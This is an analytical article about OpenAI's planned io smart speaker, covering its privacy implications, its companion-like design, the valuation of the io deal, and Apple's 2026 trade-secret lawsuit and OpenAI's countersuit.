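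A speaker that talks only when someone addresses it needs almost no information about the people around it. The device needs more context because it is meant to take the initiative as well as be quiet, and Bloomberg's sources expect it to become more proactive over time. OpenAI could reduce the amount of information it needs by letting owners set simple rules, such as no suggestions when more than one person is talking, but the device would then miss moments when its help was welcome. Maya can decide whether fewer interruptions are worth the loss of privacy, but Tom also loses some privacy and gets nothing in return.

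### Privacy and trust

Elena Wagenmans, co-founder of TAYA, told Forlini and Herrera that people find it awkward to have to ask whether an AI device is recording them. TAYA makes an AI necklace without an always-on mode, so Wagenmans has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point is still a good one, particularly for visitors, who may not know what the object on the shelf is. The battery makes the problem worse because owners can carry the camera into a bedroom.

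OpenAI has not publicly explained how it would protect the people around the device. The closest one of its executives has come to describing a safeguard was in Brockman's interview with Stern, when he passed a question about the device to ChatGPT. It guessed that the device would have "a clear privacy signal", and Brockman did not disagree. The lights that Bloomberg's sources describe could be that signal.

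A recording light is useful on a device that records only occasionally. But if a device has to follow what is happening to decide when to speak, a light that shows all sensing would be on almost constantly, and people would stop noticing it. If the light came on only when the speaker was ready for a request, the camera and microphones could be working while it was off. Neither design gives Tom a way to refuse. Stronger protections would include a physical camera cover, on-device processing, and short limits on how long data is kept. It is also unknown whether OpenAI would use what the device records to train its models.

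Some of the resistance is to OpenAI itself. Its board briefly fired Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and Forlini and Herrera suggest that buyers may hesitate to put the company's device in their homes however good it looks. "A beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit," Gary Sheng, founder of an applied-AI agency, told them. Many commenters on MacRumors, a site for Apple enthusiasts, were blunter. One of the most popular replies in July came from someone unwilling to give OpenAI "a permanent camera" at home. Apple enthusiasts are not a representative sample, and Amazon and Google already sell AI speakers that listen in people's homes. But OpenAI also wants a camera in the room and, reportedly, access to the owner's email.

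### A device built to seem alive

Bloomberg's sources said the moving parts should give people "a sense that it is alive". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, compares the design with ElliQ, a companion for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and adapts to its user. It can track appointments and measurements such as heart rate, and several times a day it starts a conversation with a joke or a question.

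For an older person living alone, those interruptions may be the best thing about the device, though they are the opposite of the calm of a cabin by a lake. OpenAI reportedly wants its speaker to be a companion as well as an aid for busy people, and the two uses call for different amounts of talking. A setting could adjust how much the speaker talks, but it couldn't stop users from becoming attached, which might happen with either use. Someone fond of a device may tell it more than they would tell a search engine and find it harder to switch off or replace. OpenAI would gain from both, since it would learn more about its users and lose fewer of them.

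Nobody outside the company can yet say how strong such attachment would be. Movement could turn out to be mainly practical, since a part that turns when the speaker responds can show people, without a screen, that it has heard them. However, the reports also describe a device with a personality of its own. That fits poorly with Ive's wish for products that people use "almost without thought", because most people do not treat something that seems alive as just a tool.

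## How the deal was judged: the business case and Apple's lawsuit

OpenAI has not released the device that io's team is building, so nobody can yet judge the deal by its product. The business case for the deal depends on four claims: OpenAI needs its own hardware, people will buy it, this team can build it, and the result will be worth the shares OpenAI gave up. The need for hardware is the easiest to defend, and demand is the most doubtful. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Apple also accuses OpenAI of building its hardware business on stolen secrets.

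### Why OpenAI wants its own hardware

Most people use ChatGPT on phones and computers whose makers set the rules. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Forlini and Herrera that this forces OpenAI to build hardware to get more control over the user's experience. They add that a device would give its owners a reason to keep using OpenAI's models, which no longer clearly lead the field, even if a rival's are just as good.

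OpenAI's place on another company's phone is not secure. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into its products, but in January 2026 it turned to Google's models to help run Siri, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*.

Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPod and worked with Ive at Apple, thinks the main problem is that Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI from getting the contextual information it needs from the iPhone. He says OpenAI therefore has to "recreate" the phone's GPS, microphones and cameras in its own product (Edwards, 2026, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*). Fadell overstates the restriction, since an iPhone app can use all three if the owner agrees. But an assistant that follows someone's whole day would need to run in the background, which Apple limits, and read other apps' data, which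 Apple prevents.

The best objection is that a new device may still depend on a phone. Fadell himself imagines a "stripped-out smartphone without a screen" that sends its data through the owner's phone to AI agents in the cloud or in an app. OpenAI would control the sensors, but Apple or Google would still control the phone. A speaker can avoid this at home by using Wi-Fi, but not elsewhere, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI is also working on a phone.

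### The Humane and Rabbit precedents

Two AI gadgets have already failed badly: the Humane AI Pin, a voice assistant that clipped onto a shirt, and the Rabbit r1, a small handheld device. Humane is the more worrying precedent. Two former Apple employees founded it and it raised $241 million, so it had the Apple experience and money that OpenAI is relying on, though less of both.

OpenAI's speaker requires less adjustment from buyers than Humane's device did. Humane had to sell people both an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar assistant, while many buyers of the speaker will already use ChatGPT and know what a smart speaker is for. They won't have to wear it or give up their phones. Voice technology has also improved, and OpenAI released a new voice product, GPT-Live, in 2026.

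But a familiar kind of product also has established competitors. ChatGPT already works on any computer or phone, as Edwards points out, so the speaker has to do something that a phone cannot. Sag considers this OpenAI's biggest challenge. OpenAI's answer seems to be a device that has more information about its owner and acts without being asked, but no one has shown that people will pay $300 or more for that. Unnamed sources told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was at one stage still scrambling for a compelling product strategy and had explored earbuds, glasses and speakers. OpenAI may have decided to make hardware before it knew what people would want it for.

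### Building it without a track record

The Work Louder keypad is the only hardware OpenAI has ever sold. Tan and many of his engineers have shipped products on an enormous scale, but they did so with Apple's resources, which they could not take with them. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) describes some of these resources, including custom machinery that Apple designs for its suppliers' factories and production capacity that it pays for years in advance.

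OpenAI can get some of the manufacturing expertise it needs by hiring companies that know how to make good hardware in volume. According to Apple, in 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged the Apple suppliers Luxshare and Goertek for components. A speaker without a screen is also a much easier first product than a phone. But the arrangement is weakened by the suppliers' desire to keep Apple's business.

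### What the shares could be worth now

The objection to the price is that it valued io at $6.5 billion, or about $118 million for each of its 55 employees, when io had no product on sale. OpenAI has since expanded the group to more than 400 people, largely by hiring, so it could probably have recruited many of io's engineers without buying the company. A defender would answer that the later recruits came because Tan, Hankey and Ive were already involved. OpenAI paid mainly for the founders, a year's head start, and a financial tie to Ive.

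OpenAI paid about $5 billion in shares for io, and those shares have since risen a great deal in value. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the time of the deal. According to Apple's complaint, it was worth $852 billion by April 2026. If OpenAI had issued no new shares in between, the sellers' stake would have been worth about $14.2 billion by then ($5 billion × 852/300).

However, OpenAI has raised a lot of money, and issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If shares issued since the deal make up 20% of the company, the sellers' original 1.67% has shrunk to 1.33%, worth about $11.4 billion. Their stake is worth $12.8 billion if new shares make up 10%, and $9.9 billion if they make up 30%, so a reasonable estimate is $10 billion to $13 billion. This assumes that OpenAI priced the shares at the $300 billion valuation, that its later restructuring treated them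 like other shares, and that its value has not changed since April 2026. Apple says the value has kept rising, so the stake may be worth more.

In hindsight, paying in shares cost OpenAI's other investors $5 billion to $8 billion more than paying in cash would have. But the shares rose almost entirely because of the rest of OpenAI's business, and the sellers took the risk that the price would fall. A better test of the deal is whether hardware adds at least 1.7% to OpenAI's value, which would make up for the shares it issued. Hardware would also have to cover the cost of the first 23% stake, several hundred salaries and a growing legal bill. The total is still a small gain for a company trying to create the successor to the phone, and that is the best argument that the deal was a sensible gamble.

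Later commentary has mostly been about strategy and execution. Forlini and Herrera called hardware a "strategic, maybe even critical" step for OpenAI but warned that success was "hardly guaranteed". The Information's prediction of a culture clash, the earliest well-known doubt, was also about execution.

### What Apple alleges

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 in the federal court in San Jose. The other defendants are io, Tan and Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. Herrera (2026) notes in *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm* that Ive is not a defendant. LoveFrom is not a defendant either. Apple brought four claims under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. Apple wants preliminary and permanent injunctions,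 the return of its information, damages and a jury trial.

The most detailed allegations concern Liu. Apple says he kept a work laptop and discovered on 9 February, 18 days after leaving, that a software bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He wrote "LOL" to a colleague still at Apple and called it "so funny". He then allegedly downloaded dozens of files over several weeks, including a compilation of more than 1,000 pages and a presentation on making and testing circuit boards. Apple also alleges that he coached the colleague, who joined OpenAI in April, on how to copy files without its security team noticing. Apple says it found the messages on its own work devices, so their wording is probably accurate even if the two sides disagree about what they mean.

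Tan's alleged conduct matters more for OpenAI because he runs the hardware group. Apple says he used one of its secret project names to ask a job candidate about an unannounced product, and told candidates to bring "Actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate was surprised that employees could take such parts out of the office. Apple also accuses him of keeping an internal document about its security checks on departing staff, and accuses him and colleagues of sharing it with new recruits before those recruits resigned from Apple.

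Apple also alleges that OpenAI or its partners got an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI by pretending that Apple had agreed. Of all the allegations, this one most directly concerns the device's appearance, and so LoveFrom's work.

Apple also disputes the official history of io. It says io was OpenAI's "dedicated hardware vehicle" from the start and alleges that OpenAI controlled its hiring, suppliers and designs. If so, OpenAI later paid billions for a company it already ran. But Apple has a legal reason to argue this, since it wants to hold OpenAI responsible for what io did. Part of its evidence is that io's chief executive has worked for OpenAI since 2023. That proves little about the period before the merger, because OpenAI could have made him chief executive afterwards.

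### OpenAI's denials

After a short initial denial, OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a blog post with messages and emails attached. OpenAI argues that Apple employees kept asking Liu for help after he left, that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access, and that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

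The messages support part of this. They show former colleagues asking Liu technical questions as late as March 2026, and Liu telling them where to look in Apple's folders. One person on the thread called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave. Apple's staff were evidently careless about the boundary, but helping them find a file does not explain why Liu would download dozens of files for himself. In the post, OpenAI also does not address the claim about bringing parts to interviews.

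Both companies also gave misleading accounts of their contact in February. Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns and that OpenAI "never responded". OpenAI replies that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed the wrong person. The emails show that Gross sent OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, a letter about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. Minutes later Gross sent Chang a second email, meant for one of those employees, thanking him for a phone call. Chang, who had never spoken to Gross, complained to Apple that Gross was lying.

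So OpenAI responded without addressing the concern itself. OpenAI also writes that Apple said it was "resolving any issues", but Gross had used those words about the other man's offer to cooperate. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is similarly critical of how much weight OpenAI gives to one misdirected email.

### Hiring people and taking documents

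OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees is legal in California, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). The figure of more than 400 former Apple employees is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing by itself. But Lemley said that if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI". Apple's complaint mixes the hiring with the alleged theft.

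The distinction mattered in a case brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed its trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from xAI's former staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple's complaint is stronger on this point because it describes particular files and messages and accuses an OpenAI executive personally.

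The technology analyst Ben Thompson sees the suit as a warning to Apple's staff. Reece (2026) quotes him as writing that Apple thinks it owns "your mind and knowledge" as well as your laptop. That complaint is fair when an employer tries to stop people from using their skills elsewhere, but it does not excuse an employee who keeps a company laptop.

### What the judge has ruled

Judge Edward Davila has issued orders about evidence and approved an agreement between the parties. He has not decided whether anyone stole a trade secret.

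Apple made five demands of OpenAI before asking for a preliminary injunction on 3 August. OpenAI agreed to three: to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, halt any ongoing use or disclosure, and preserve evidence. It would not agree to let Apple inspect devices and accounts or to search its own systems for Apple's information, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. Apple also told the court that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

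OpenAI moved to dismiss the case two days later. It argued that Apple had not shown it owned "a protectable trade secret" or plausibly alleged that any defendant had misappropriated one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Apple replied that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, would answer these arguments. Davila does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

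On 31 August, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence and said Liu had used a confidential circuit diagram in his new job (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*). OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making".

Davila ordered expedited discovery on 13 October. The fullest account of his order is *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* confirms the main points. Apple's expert had concluded that Liu used one of Apple's secret files in March, and that in June he told the former colleague to have Apple devices "restored", which could erase them. The defendants replied that Apple did not claim either of them had deleted or restored anything. Davila found Apple's concern about losing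 evidence "well-taken", but declined to decide between the experts.

Davila gave Apple only part of what it wanted. The defendants had to hand over copies of devices they had already collected and their guides for interviewing Apple candidates, and Apple could question Tan, Liu and the former colleague under oath. Davila refused Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and wrote that OpenAI's fear of Apple searching a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous".

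The court had set a hearing on the injunction for 1 October, but the parties eventually reached their own agreement on the injunction, which Davila approved on 16 October. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information. They also had to submit copies of devices and accounts holding it for inspection by Apple's expert within 14 days. Davila then declared the injunction request moot, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

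In October, OpenAI accepted a form of the inspection it had resisted in August. Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. This is technically true, but it leaves out that OpenAI had agreed to the terms and that Davila had not found any such use.

### The countersuit and the 481 alleged secrets

Two days before that agreement took effect, OpenAI accused a former worker of taking device files to Apple and asked the court for time to investigate and perhaps sue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple said it had searched for OpenAI's information, found none, and asked for more details, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (2026).

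OpenAI countersued on 27 November for trade-secret theft, interference with contracts and unfair competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* that OpenAI alleges Apple has been "coercing and threatening" suppliers the two companies share. OpenAI also accuses Apple of using employment rules to trap staff who want to leave. Apple called the countersuit an attempt to distract from Apple's own case. The supplier claim could matter more to the devices than the missing files, because OpenAI can replace a leaked plan more easily than an experienced factory.

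Three days later Apple asked to expand its complaint from the 104 alleged secrets it had listed in August to at least 481, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026). The additions include information about product strategy, costs, sales and personnel. Apple also alleges that Tan copied the contents of his work MacBook before leaving. Davila had not yet decided whether to allow the new complaint.

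Apple called the 481 alleged secrets "the tip of the iceberg", a phrase it had also used in July. The longer list came after months of discovery, so Apple has probably found new material. But Apple decides what to list and how to divide it up, and we can't tell from the total how many items are truly secret or how many OpenAI used. OpenAI told the court in October that it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" because its devices are designed for the AI era, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Alleges 481 Secrets Stolen by OpenAI Are 'Tip' of Iceberg* (2026). That reply is not strong either, because a new kind of device still needs circuit boards, batteries and a metal case.

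### The likely effect on the devices

Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a professor of intellectual property law at Cardozo School of Law, told Forlini and Herrera that the suit was more likely to "slow, compartmentalize, and reshape" the project than to kill it. OpenAI might have to isolate files or employees, redo engineering work, give up a manufacturing process or replace a supplier. Any of these would be most expensive late in development, and the design of the first device was reportedly final by July 2026. A ruling against a metal finish or a circuit could force OpenAI to reopen the design.

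The trial is due in July 2027, according to Colliander (2026), in *Apple*, but OpenAI could ship its first device from the end of February. Davila's orders so far do not prevent this, as long as the device does not use Apple's confidential information. Apple could ask for a new injunction if the inspection turns up evidence that it does. The companies could also settle before the trial, as Apple did in 2024 with Rivos, a chip startup it had sued two years earlier over similar claims.
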